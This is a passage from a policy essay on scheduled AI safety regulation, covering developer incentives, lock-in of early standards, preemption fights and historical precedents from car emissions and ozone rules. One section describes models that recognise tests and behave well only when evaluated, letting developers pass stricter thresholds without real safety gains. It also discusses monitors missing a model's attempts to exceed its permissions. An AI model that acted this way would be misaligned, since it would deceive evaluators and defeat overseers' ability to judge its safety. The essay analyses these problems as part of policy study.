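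Earlier notice would also have saved only some of the money. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. It would have had to pay engineers to build the protections anyway. With earlier notice, it could have avoided some of the idle time and moved its work to the new environments between runs instead of stopping them.

### Knowing when, or knowing what

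Developers know when they have to be ready for a date-based step, but the requirement may change before then if models turn out differently than the rule-maker expected. If a capability triggers the step instead, developers know what danger they have to guard against but not when they will have to do so.

Suppose the same $200 million safeguard becomes compulsory once a model can break into well-defended systems unaided. The company is sure the regulator will enforce the rule, and thinks its first such model is equally likely to arrive at any time from six to twenty-four months from now. If it starts building the safeguard today, it will finish in twelve months. The model then has a one-in-three chance of arriving first, and the expected delay is one month, which costs $25 million. If the company waits six months to start, the chance rises to two in three and the expected delay to four months,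 which costs $100 million.

So a company that is sure of enforcement can plan without a date by starting early and accepting some risk of being late. If the rule applied from a fixed date fifteen months away, the company could wait three months before starting and still be ready on time. The fixed date is better for the company, but there is an even chance that the dangerous model arrives before the rule applies.

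OpenAI had a capability-based step for cybersecurity, and even after Astra existed, it was unsure whether the model had reached that step. It suspected on 7 August that Astra might be critical, but it needed further tests and didn't conclude that it was until 1 September. Although 25 days isn't long, a developer that waits for a definite result before starting a year's work loses that time.

Anthropic's delay has the opposite problem. Staff have a date, January, but Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on his essay, objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. Anthropic's staff may know the targets in detail, but a competitor that wanted to adopt the same standard would have to guess at them.

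A vague requirement gives the company less reason to prepare. Let *q* be the chance that the safeguard it builds is the one the regulator wants, and suppose that the wrong safeguard is no better than none. Then the company should build only if *p* × *q* is more than 40 percent. If it thinks it has a 60 percent chance of guessing the requirement correctly, it needs to be 67 percent sure of enforcement. If that chance is below 40 percent, it shouldn't build the safeguard even if enforcement is certain.

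This is a serious difficulty for any schedule that covers models nobody has built yet. But a company can usually divide the work. Suppose $120 million of the $200 million is for restricted clusters and security staff, which almost any version of the rule would require, and the remaining $80 million is for one kind of monitor. The company can start on the clusters now and wait to build the monitor until the regulator settles the details. The announcement only has to be specific about the parts that take longest to build.

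### Whether developers will believe it

A company that has watched Anthropic drop its pledge to pause has reason to doubt that a distant step in a schedule will take effect. If it expects the 2029 step to be dropped too, it will sensibly not spend its $200 million.

Developers don't need to be certain, though. In the invented example, a probability of a little over 40 percent is enough to justify preparing, given a year's notice and a clear requirement. A larger penalty of $1 billion would lower that threshold further, to 20 percent. Amodei wants legislation that would let the authorities block both the training and the release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. A blocked training run would probably cost far more than a fine, so even a sceptical company might prepare.

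The economics of irreversible investment gives this argument less support. A company can't sell a half-built monitoring system, so it loses the money it spent if the regulator abandons the planned requirement. If the company expects to find out whether the requirement will take effect, it may do better to wait, even if preparing now looks worthwhile. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

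Suppose the company has a year's notice and thinks there is an even chance that the step survives a vote in six months. Building the safeguard at once costs $200 million. If the company waits and the step survives, it spends the same $200 million and loses another $150 million by releasing six months late. If the step fails, it spends nothing. Waiting therefore costs $175 million on average, so the company waits. It would build at once only if it thought the chance of survival was above 57 percent, not just above 40 percent.

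Longer notice makes waiting more attractive. With eighteen months, the company could wait six months for the vote, build for a year, and still finish on time. But that leaves no margin if the work takes longer than a year, and safety work often overruns. A legislature that wants developers to start early should therefore settle doubts about a step early, for example by voting on the penalties when it announces the step.

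Whether developers believe a schedule also depends on whether anyone can check what companies do. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the run begin. But Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic moved something. That risk gave investors a reason to rely on the statement, and developers need a similar reason to rely on a schedule.

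### Whether rivals have to comply

A cautious developer can lose customers, staff and its technical lead to a less cautious one. OpenAI says it doesn't know whether its competitors hold themselves to comparable standards, and argues that shared standards would protect developers that take care. Amodei (2026) likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give companies time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI and Anthropic, which Amodei runs, would both benefit from rules that slowed their rivals, so their claims aren't conclusive, but the incentive they describe is real.

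In the invented example, suppose the rule applies to only one company, and rivals take $150 million of its sales while its engineers work on the safeguard. That brings the cost of preparing now to $350 million, and the company prepares only if enforcement is more than 70 percent likely. If every company has to build the safeguard, the company avoids most of the lost sales, and the threshold falls back toward 40 percent.

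The 2026 stops are a reason to doubt that the loss is so large. OpenAI slowed Astra on its own, which may be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic postponed its pretraining without waiting for anyone else. It also held back some releases while it improved its detection of misuse, and delayed one advanced model's full internal use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, the Associated Press reported.

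The share price is poor evidence, since investors had known about a delay from the prospectus for a month, and index funds had to buy the stock that day. Short pauses also don't prove that companies would accept long ones alone. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling the extra time "very substantial in a race" in which leads are so short. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches mentions that Anthropic gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had probably lost it much of a lead of several months. Voluntary restraint is evidently possible, but a company that lost its lead every time it was careful might not stay careful for long.

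Rules for American companies alone would protect each company only from losing ground to the other American ones. Amodei puts their lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months or a little less. If every American company stopped for six weeks, their order would stay the same, but they would lose between 12 and 23 percent of that lead. The loss would be modest for one stop but large for a series of them. The companies would also need the government's help to coordinate some kinds of delay, because of antitrust law.

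A rule can also bind rivals on paper without changing what they do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a legislature could specify risk reports that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game if they chose to. He adds that Anthropic has one framework written for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. If a rival can satisfy the regulator with a well-written document, the company that spends $200 million on a working safeguard is at the same competitive disadvantage as if it had acted alone. Requirements that an outsider can test therefore support this premise much better than requirements to submit a report.

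Common standards can also protect companies that don't prepare. A company that releases its model a year late loses fewer customers if its competitors are late too, because those customers have nothing better to switch to. Suppose this reduces its lost sales from $300 million to $100 million. The total cost of being unprepared then drops to $300 million, and a company prepares only if it thinks enforcement is more than 67 percent likely. If all the companies expect each other to be late, they may all decide to wait. A single company can end this protection by preparing, provided that the regulator lets it release on time while holding the others back.

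A rule that applies to every company may still affect some more than others. Suppose a capability-based step requires the one-year safeguard, and all companies start building it on the day of the announcement. The leading company has a dangerous model after nine months and must hold it for three more. A company three months behind finishes its model just as its safeguard is ready, so the two release together. Under a date-based step that began in the twelfth month, the leader could release its model in the ninth, without the safeguard, and keep its lead. Leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer dates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed capability thresholds anyway, which is some evidence that they want more from a common standard than protection for their lead.

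## The argument that early standards get locked in

Rule-makers write the first safety standards for a technology when they know least about it, and in AI the developers help to write them. Once a standard exists, it tends to persist. Models become more capable, so a standard that was modest in 2027 may protect people very little in 2030. If these premises are true, an early standard could leave the public worse protected than a later one based on better knowledge.

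A schedule can still lock in early standards even though its later steps are stricter, because the rule-maker also writes those steps early, with the same limited knowledge. If step 2 relies on a poor test, raising the pass mark in step 3 won't make the test better.

The first premise is mostly right. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out an early plan for government regulation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Three of the six main authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but the plan would have restricted their employers. It called for enforcement by governments and suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations. Developers also know more than anyone else about training these models, but whoever writes the first draft has a large influence on what everyone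 else argues about.

### Level, measurement and institution

Three different things can get stuck: how much a rule requires, how people measure compliance, and who applies the rule.

Suppose a step requires monitors to catch 99 percent of a model's attempts to exceed its permissions. If the model makes such an attempt in one task out of 10,000 and the developer runs a million tasks a day, there are 100 attempts a day and the monitors miss one. If use grows to 100 million tasks a day, the monitors miss 100 attempts a day while still meeting the standard. To get back to one, the rule-maker would have to require 99.99 percent. This kind of lock-in, in which the required level is stuck, is the easiest to repair because the rule-maker knows which number to change and needs only enough votes to change it.

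Measurements are harder to replace. Suppose developers adopt a per-token perplexity limit despite Manheim's objection, and later agree that a per-word limit would be fairer. They would have to rescore their old models and negotiate a new limit. In the earlier example of two equally good models, the per-token limit stopped Developer B and let Developer A continue. Developer A would lose that advantage under the fairer measure, so it would have a reason to defend the per-token limit.

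The institution is probably the slowest to change. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the office would get $300 million over three years and already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An office that depends on cooperation will tend to hire people who are good at testing models and getting along with companies. Congress could later give it the power to stop a training run, but its staff might have little experience of forcing companies to comply. If the same office also decides when to revise the levels and the tests, a weak institution can keep those weak as well.

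### How fast tests lose value

The premise that capability advances faster than the standard has good support. In early 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person less than 10 minutes. A year later, they could do so for some tasks that take about half an hour, according to Bengio and colleagues. A rule-maker who set a warning threshold at half an hour in early 2025 would have set it at about three times what the best agents could do, and they would have reached it in roughly one year.

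In the same period, leading models reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so those questions could no longer show much about the limits of the models' abilities. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored full marks on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A regulator that had written ExploitBench into a schedule could still use it to recognise models like Astra, but not to tell Astra from a far more dangerous successor.

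A test result can also become outdated even if the model's name stays the same, because developers keep improving the model after pretraining. A test from January may therefore be weak evidence of what the same base model can do in June.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a worse problem for a fixed standard. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

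Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers see it misbehave 2 percent of the time. Its successor is just as bad in real use but recognises 98 percent of tests, so testers see it misbehave only 0.2 percent of the time. If the schedule allows misbehaviour in at most 1 percent of tests, the first model fails and the second passes. The second would still pass if the schedule's next step lowered the limit to 0.5 percent. The developer can therefore meet a requirement that is twice as strict on paper without having made the model any safer.

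A regulator could respond by keeping tests secret, replacing them often, and checking whether models recognise them. It would need the legal power to do so without a new statute. Anthropic made this point when it endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, saying that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops.

### Why a weak standard persists

Some standards persist simply because legislatures are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A legislature might revise a complicated law once in the four years that AI models took to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But four other mechanisms can keep a weak standard in place even when the legislature has time to change it.

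One reason early standards get locked in is that the first number becomes the starting point for later bargaining. Suppose safety researchers want outside evaluators to have a new model for six months before release, companies want no such rule, and the first law settles on two weeks. At the next negotiation, four weeks will sound like a bold demand because it doubles the existing period, even though it is less than a fifth of what the researchers originally thought necessary.

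Zvi Mowshowitz saw this danger when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in autumn 2026. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it a very bad sign that the company would offer such a text as "a template or anchor". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, and promised changes to parts of it. Criticism can therefore change an early draft, at least before a legislature votes on it. Manheim noticed a similar anchoring effect on the day of OpenAI's perplexity proposal, when accounts friendly to the company rallied to defend the idea at length, although OpenAI employees were saying that it wasn't a specific proposal.

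Anchoring can also help a schedule. If the law already contains a strict step for 2029, that step is the starting point, and anyone who wants a weaker one has to argue for the change. A flat standard lacks this advantage because it has no stricter step for 2029.

Companies also resist changes to a rule when they have invested in meeting it. Suppose five developers have each spent $200 million on monitors that satisfy the current rule, and researchers then find that a different kind of monitor works much better at the same price. The companies can't recover the money they have spent, but keeping the old rule would save them another $1 billion in total, and they could spend part of that on lobbying. They would resist less if the new requirement built on the old one. For example, a company that has secured its model weights against criminal gangs can use most of that work when it has to secure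 them against states.

Incumbents may even defend a costly rule if it takes a larger share of entrants' revenue than of their own. Suppose compliance costs any developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 10 percent for one with $500 million. The House draft limits this effect by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The effect explains why a bad rule might survive, but not why it would be lax. It is most likely to preserve requirements, such as long reports, that need many staff but little change in how a company trains its models.

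Finally, people may come to treat compliance with the law as proof that a company has done enough. A company's lawyers can then advise it to do only what the statute requires. The strength of this effect depends mostly on whether a company that complies can still be liable for harm, and whether states may require more than the federal government does.

### Amodei's floor and the fight over preemption

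In the United States, people harmed by a company's failure to take reasonable care can generally sue it. Suppose a developer has passed every test a statute requires and is considering an extra safeguard that costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the safeguard is worth buying because it saves $50 million on average. The developer would save nothing by buying it, however, if complying with the statute protected it from lawsuits.

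Amodei wants to keep that incentive. In the November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them. He also says liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Large developers disagree about liability rules, however. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing state bills on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe.

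The second question is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Amodei says a federal law should primarily be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, describes the proposal the same way. A state that finds the federal tests outdated can require better ones if the federal law is a floor, but has to wait for Congress to act if it is a ceiling.

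The White House takes nearly the opposite position. In its March 2026 blueprint, it would let states enforce general fraud and child-protection laws but says they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, its AI adviser at the time, said a patchwork of 50 state regimes threatened innovation and the American lead. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it unifies the rules and preempts state ones, since a patchwork is costly and confusing.

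That argument has some force for training runs in particular. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for everyone. A federal schedule that gave eighteen months' notice would help developers much less if any state could add a requirement with three months' notice. Congress could require states to give the same notice as the federal government, which would let developers plan ahead and still allow states to be stricter.

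Most federal drafts of 2026 offered some safety rules in exchange for preemption:

| Draft | What developers would have to accept | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan, House, June | Published safety plans, outside audits every six months, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Power over how developers build models, for three years |
| Senate negotiators, September | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Their AI laws, which the draft would override |
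| Anthropic, autumn | Public disclosure of tests, incident reporting, and a way for the Commerce Department to ask a court to block a model | Some AI safety laws, but not laws on child protection, whistleblowers or liability |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate terms. In the House draft, the freeze on state laws and the transparency and audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This limits lock-in, but three years is more than four times the time between OpenAI's preparations for High and for Critical cyber capabilities.

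Anthropic's position is hard to pin down. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said in June that Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. Cimino defended "narrow, even scalpel-like" preemption, and pointed out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that constrains neither the states nor the federal government. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, objects that the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and that it would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation whatever Amodei writes. Anthropic could prove him wrong by publicly supporting a bill that contains Amodei's five principles and leaves the states free to go further.

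Mowshowitz would accept preemption for content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but only in the narrowest form for frontier models. The House draft does roughly the reverse, letting states keep regulating how people use AI but not how companies build it. If lock-in is the main worry, he has the better argument, because a mistaken rule on frontier training could do much more damage before Congress corrects it than a mistaken rule on content labels would.

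### Capture by large developers

Some critics think the developers want a weak standard. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn that a federal law with basic disclosure duties and a ban on stricter state rules could be as harmful as no regulation, because it would make the industry's existing conduct look legitimate. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. As calls for bans grew in 2019, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state later passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits, although many campaigners had wanted to stop the police from using the technology.

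It is a single case, and the campaigners might not have got their ban anyway, but it shows how a company can use support for a mild rule to oppose a strict one. A more specific weakness of the House draft is that developers would hire their own auditors. The auditors would need a licence and would have full access to records, staff and systems, but an auditor that wants the same client six months later has a reason to be lenient unless the licensing office checks its work.

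Other people suspect developers of wanting rules that are too strict. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance. The two suspicions could both be right, because a rule can be expensive enough to keep out a small competitor and still require little that the largest companies don't already do. Most leading developers test their models before release anyway, so a law that only required these tests would change their behaviour very little.

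Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that even an honest regulator would fail if it judged models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose later. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." The approval could also do harm by making customers, investors and other governments less cautious.

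### A modest first step

The usual reply is that a weak first rule builds the institutions and expertise that a stronger one will need. Anderljung and colleagues list registration and reporting among the basic building blocks of regulation, because a regulator that can't see how developers train their models doesn't know what to regulate. If Congress passed the House draft, the Commerce Department would have three years to hire staff, auditors would learn to read a developer's records, and the courts would settle what the statute means. A later Congress that wanted to require approval before training could give the job to people who already knew the companies.

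Anthropic supported state laws that required companies to publish their safety practices, and in June 2026 it said transparency alone was no longer sufficient. This is evidence that supporters of a first step may still want more. It is weaker evidence that legislatures will pass stricter laws, because each new law needs a majority.

The other reply is that the alternative to a weak rule may be no rule at all. Suppose a strong law would prevent half of the expected harm from AI, and a weak law would prevent a tenth. If Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing the strong law after rejecting the weak one, rejecting the weak law prevents a tenth of the harm on average. Passing the weak law prevents at least as much, even if it ends any chance of a strong one. If the chance is 40 percent, rejecting the weak law prevents a fifth of the harm on average, and passing it is better only if the chance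 of strengthening it later stays above 25 percent.

So the disagreement is largely about how likely a strong law is and how much a weak one reduces that likelihood. But if the weak federal law preempted state laws that would themselves have prevented a tenth of the harm, it would add nothing in the meantime and could only make a stronger law less likely. The argument for a modest first step is therefore much better when the federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed than when it bars them from going further.

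### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, reject starting modestly. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need approval before deployment, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Sanders saying, "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules."

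Some employees of the companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who said he was speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Manheim likewise thinks the right first step is to stop all training until there are agreed rules.

Under a schedule, companies keep training while the regulator struggles to write a better test, so they benefit from stalling. The bill's pause removes that benefit by making them wait until the regulator has finished. But it also gives them a strong reason to press for quick and easy rules, and those rules could get locked in too.

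The ban also needs a way to measure whether an AI is superintelligent. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their press release refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that equalled people in a third of all domains might meet the first definition but not the second. After the pause, the department would also have to judge advanced models individually, which Westover and Sheffield think nobody can do reliably.

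Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence would address this concern through diplomacy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Sanders compares this with Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules.

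## Staged standards in other industries

Long before anyone proposed a schedule for AI training, governments announced pollution and fuel standards that would get stricter years later. Several of these schedules have ended, so there is some evidence on whether companies use the notice to prepare and whether early standards become hard to change. Five of them, four for American cars and trucks and one for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had very different results.

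Some of the five were technology-forcing standards, which companies can't meet with existing technology (Gerard and Lave 2007, *Experiments in technology forcing*). Requiring a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, Pachocki's example of a safety milestone, would be another.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90 percent in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent in 1976 models. The limits in the table, in grams per mile, come from Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), and the government's 1973 decision to grant a delay.

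| Pollutant | Limit in 1970 | Limit promised in the 1970 Act | Actual national limit for 1975 | What became of the promised limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 for 1975 | 1.5 | Postponed to 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 for 1975 | 15 | Postponed to 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 for 1976 | 3.1 | Replaced by 1.0 for 1981 |

Carmakers said they couldn't meet the standards in the 1970 Clean Air Act bill. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings. But the industry's researchers had concluded in the 1950s that the catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust pollutants into harmless gases, was the most promising approach.

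California already had reason to doubt carmakers' claims about feasibility. Dexter recounts that in March 1964 they told the state they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

The 1970 Act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year only, on four conditions. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or public health, and the company had to have tried in good faith to meet the limits. The company also had to show that the technology wasn't available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated otherwise. Five companies applied in 1972. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them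 all, and four went to court. The court sent the matter back to him, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one.

In his second decision, in April 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits (reprinted in U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). In California, which bought about a tenth of new American cars, the limits were strict enough to require converters on all 1975 passenger cars. He thought most models sold elsewhere could meet the limits without them. He feared that if the whole industry introduced converters in a single year, parts shortages and assembly defects could seriously disrupt the economy, and he wanted every manufacturer to gain experience on a smaller scale first.

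Carmakers put converters on most new cars nationwide from the 1975 model year. The full cuts took much longer. By March 1975 the industry was seeking another one-year suspension, according to an article from *Science* reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). In 1977 Congress moved the remaining dates to 1980 and 1981 and set the nitrogen oxide limit at two and a half times the original figure. Carmakers didn't agree to go below the 0.4 grams promised for 1976 until a 1998 deal, which set the limit at 0.3 grams according to Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA*.

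Technology explains only part of the delay. In 1976 Volvo certified a car that met all three of the original limits. It used a new three-way converter, which a General Motors vice president had called "a theoretical possibility" the year before. But the car had only four cylinders, and manufacturers didn't fit the system to six- and eight-cylinder engines until about two years later.

The same companies faced a similar demand over airbags, also in 1970. A federal safety rule required carmakers to fit protection that worked without any action by the passenger, which in practice meant airbags. The deadline was July 1973 for front seats and a year later for all seats. The safety regulators changed their plans several times and missed their goals. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave explain this by the safety agency's power to postpone its own deadlines, while EPA needed an act of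 Congress. This is only partly right, since Ruckelshaus did grant a delay himself, but he couldn't grant a long one. Lee and colleagues think the technology also mattered, because carmakers and suppliers had to develop these complex systems together.

So the Act supports the planning argument, but with a large qualification. Carmakers had known about converters for about fifteen years but started using them only once a deadline was close. By 1975 the national limits were below the 1970 level by 63 percent for hydrocarbons and 56 percent for carbon monoxide. But a supplier that had built factories for the original dates would have waited five or six years for the full demand.

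### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators that destroy the ozone layer. Developed countries would begin in 1993 and reach half their 1986 consumption by 1998, according to EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In 1990, governments meeting in London changed the goal from half to zero by 2000. In 1992, in Copenhagen, they brought the final date forward again, to the end of 1995. (Enviropedia's *Montreal Protocol*, which gives that date, puts the original target in 1999.)

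A refrigerator manufacturer that had planned in 1988 to halve its use of CFCs within ten years therefore had to replace all of them in about seven. The published schedule had been far off on both the date and the amount, but the manufacturer probably lost little of its investment, because any equipment it had bought to work without CFCs was still useful. A company that had invested in using CFCs more sparingly did worse.

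Companies kept up with the stricter schedule. EPA estimates that the United States phased out the most damaging group of chemicals four to six years faster than people had predicted in 1990, and for 30 percent less money. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that the treaty's members had cut their total consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent by 2011, and that most members met most of their goals well ahead of schedule. Both organisations helped run the programme they praise, but the reported cut is so large that consumption almost certainly fell.

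Two features of the treaty made it easier to tighten. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* notes that its members had expected amendments from the start, and that trade rules stopped companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty and exporting back into it. Substitutes also appeared quickly. An American ban on CFCs in spray cans had already led companies to develop other propellants and new pumps, which Lee and colleagues say were cheaper than what they replaced. The treaty is the clearest counterexample to the fear of lock-in, because governments replaced its weak first standard within three years even though industry had to invest in meeting it.

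### California's zero-emission mandate

California tried to force carmakers to sell a technology that turned out not to be ready. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required that zero-emission vehicles, then meaning battery cars, make up 2 percent of sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. The first two steps applied to the seven largest manufacturers, and the third to all but small manufacturers. The board also told its staff to report on progress by the spring of 1992 and at least every two years after that.

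Manufacturers had eight years' notice of the first step, but never had to meet it. In 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped the 2 and 5 percent steps and kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003, according to its *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004). In 1998 it began to give partial credit for extremely clean cars that still burned fuel. When it later reaffirmed the mandate, about 2,300 electric vehicles were on the state's roads, according to its *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. They belonged to a demonstration fleet that carmakers had been required to supply.

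The board changed the rules again in January 2001, offering manufacturers a choice of ways to comply. Automotive Fleet's *CARB Holds Firm to its Zero-Emission Vehicle Rules* (2001) put the resulting requirement at between 4,450 and 15,450 electric cars from 2003. By October the board had halved the 2003 requirement to 2 percent of sales, the share originally scheduled for 1998, as WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported. Batteries were still too expensive and didn't perform well enough.

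The California board also weakened its schedule by removing the small early steps, which left a single jump from almost nothing to 10 percent. Ruckelshaus had added a small first step so that manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters before they needed millions of them. After the 1996 change, a California manufacturer that doubted the 2003 date had even more reason to wait, because the board had shown that it would back down and nobody would be producing the cars in volume beforehand.

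Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that the mandate may have prompted General Motors to build its EV1 electric car, and the board's retreat toward hybrids still reduced emissions. But eight to thirteen years of notice didn't lead to an affordable battery.

### Fuel economy after 1985

American fuel-economy standards are the best example of lock-in among the five. New cars averaged about 13 miles per gallon in 1974. A 1975 law required each carmaker's new cars to average 18 in 1978, rising in steps to 27.5 in 1985. Manufacturers made their cars much smaller. The federal energy statistics agency, EIA, reports that average fuel economy improved significantly after the standards took effect, then levelled off for a long period. High oil prices in the 1970s also led buyers to want smaller cars, so the schedule was not the only cause of the improvement.

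The law set 27.5 miles per gallon for 1985 "and thereafter", with no further steps. After carmakers petitioned for relief, the Transportation Department lowered the standard to 26.0 for the 1986 to 1988 models. *CAFE history*, an account by an industry coalition, says the department did this because buyers had gone back to larger cars and because it wanted to protect jobs. The standard later returned to 27.5 and, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a summary of the rules, remained almost unchanged through the 2011 model year.

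In 1990 two senators proposed raising the fuel economy standard by 40 percent over ten years, but opponents blocked the bill on the Senate floor. When the Clinton administration began work on stricter standards for light trucks, Congress used a spending bill to forbid it and kept the ban in place from 1995 to 2000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Driving to 54.5 MPG* (2011). Congress had evidence by 2002 that improvement was feasible, when the National Academy of Sciences estimated that carmakers could improve cars by 12 to 27 percent and light trucks by 25 to 42 percent at reasonable cost, without loss of performance or safety. But it didn't pass a new target until December 2007, when it chose 35 miles per gallon by 2020.

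A small automatic increase would have done better. If the 1975 law had raised the car standard by 1 percent a year after 1985, the standard would have reached 35 miles per gallon in 2010 without another vote. (The 2007 target also covered light trucks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.) Congress could still have repealed the increases, but opponents of stricter standards would have had to win that vote, instead of only having to prevent a vote on raising the standard.

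The separate standard for light trucks, which included vans and sport utility vehicles, caused further trouble. It stood at 20.7 miles per gallon until 2004. As families bought these vehicles instead of ordinary cars, more of the market fell under the weaker standard without anyone loosening the rules.

### The 2007 truck standards and the rush to buy

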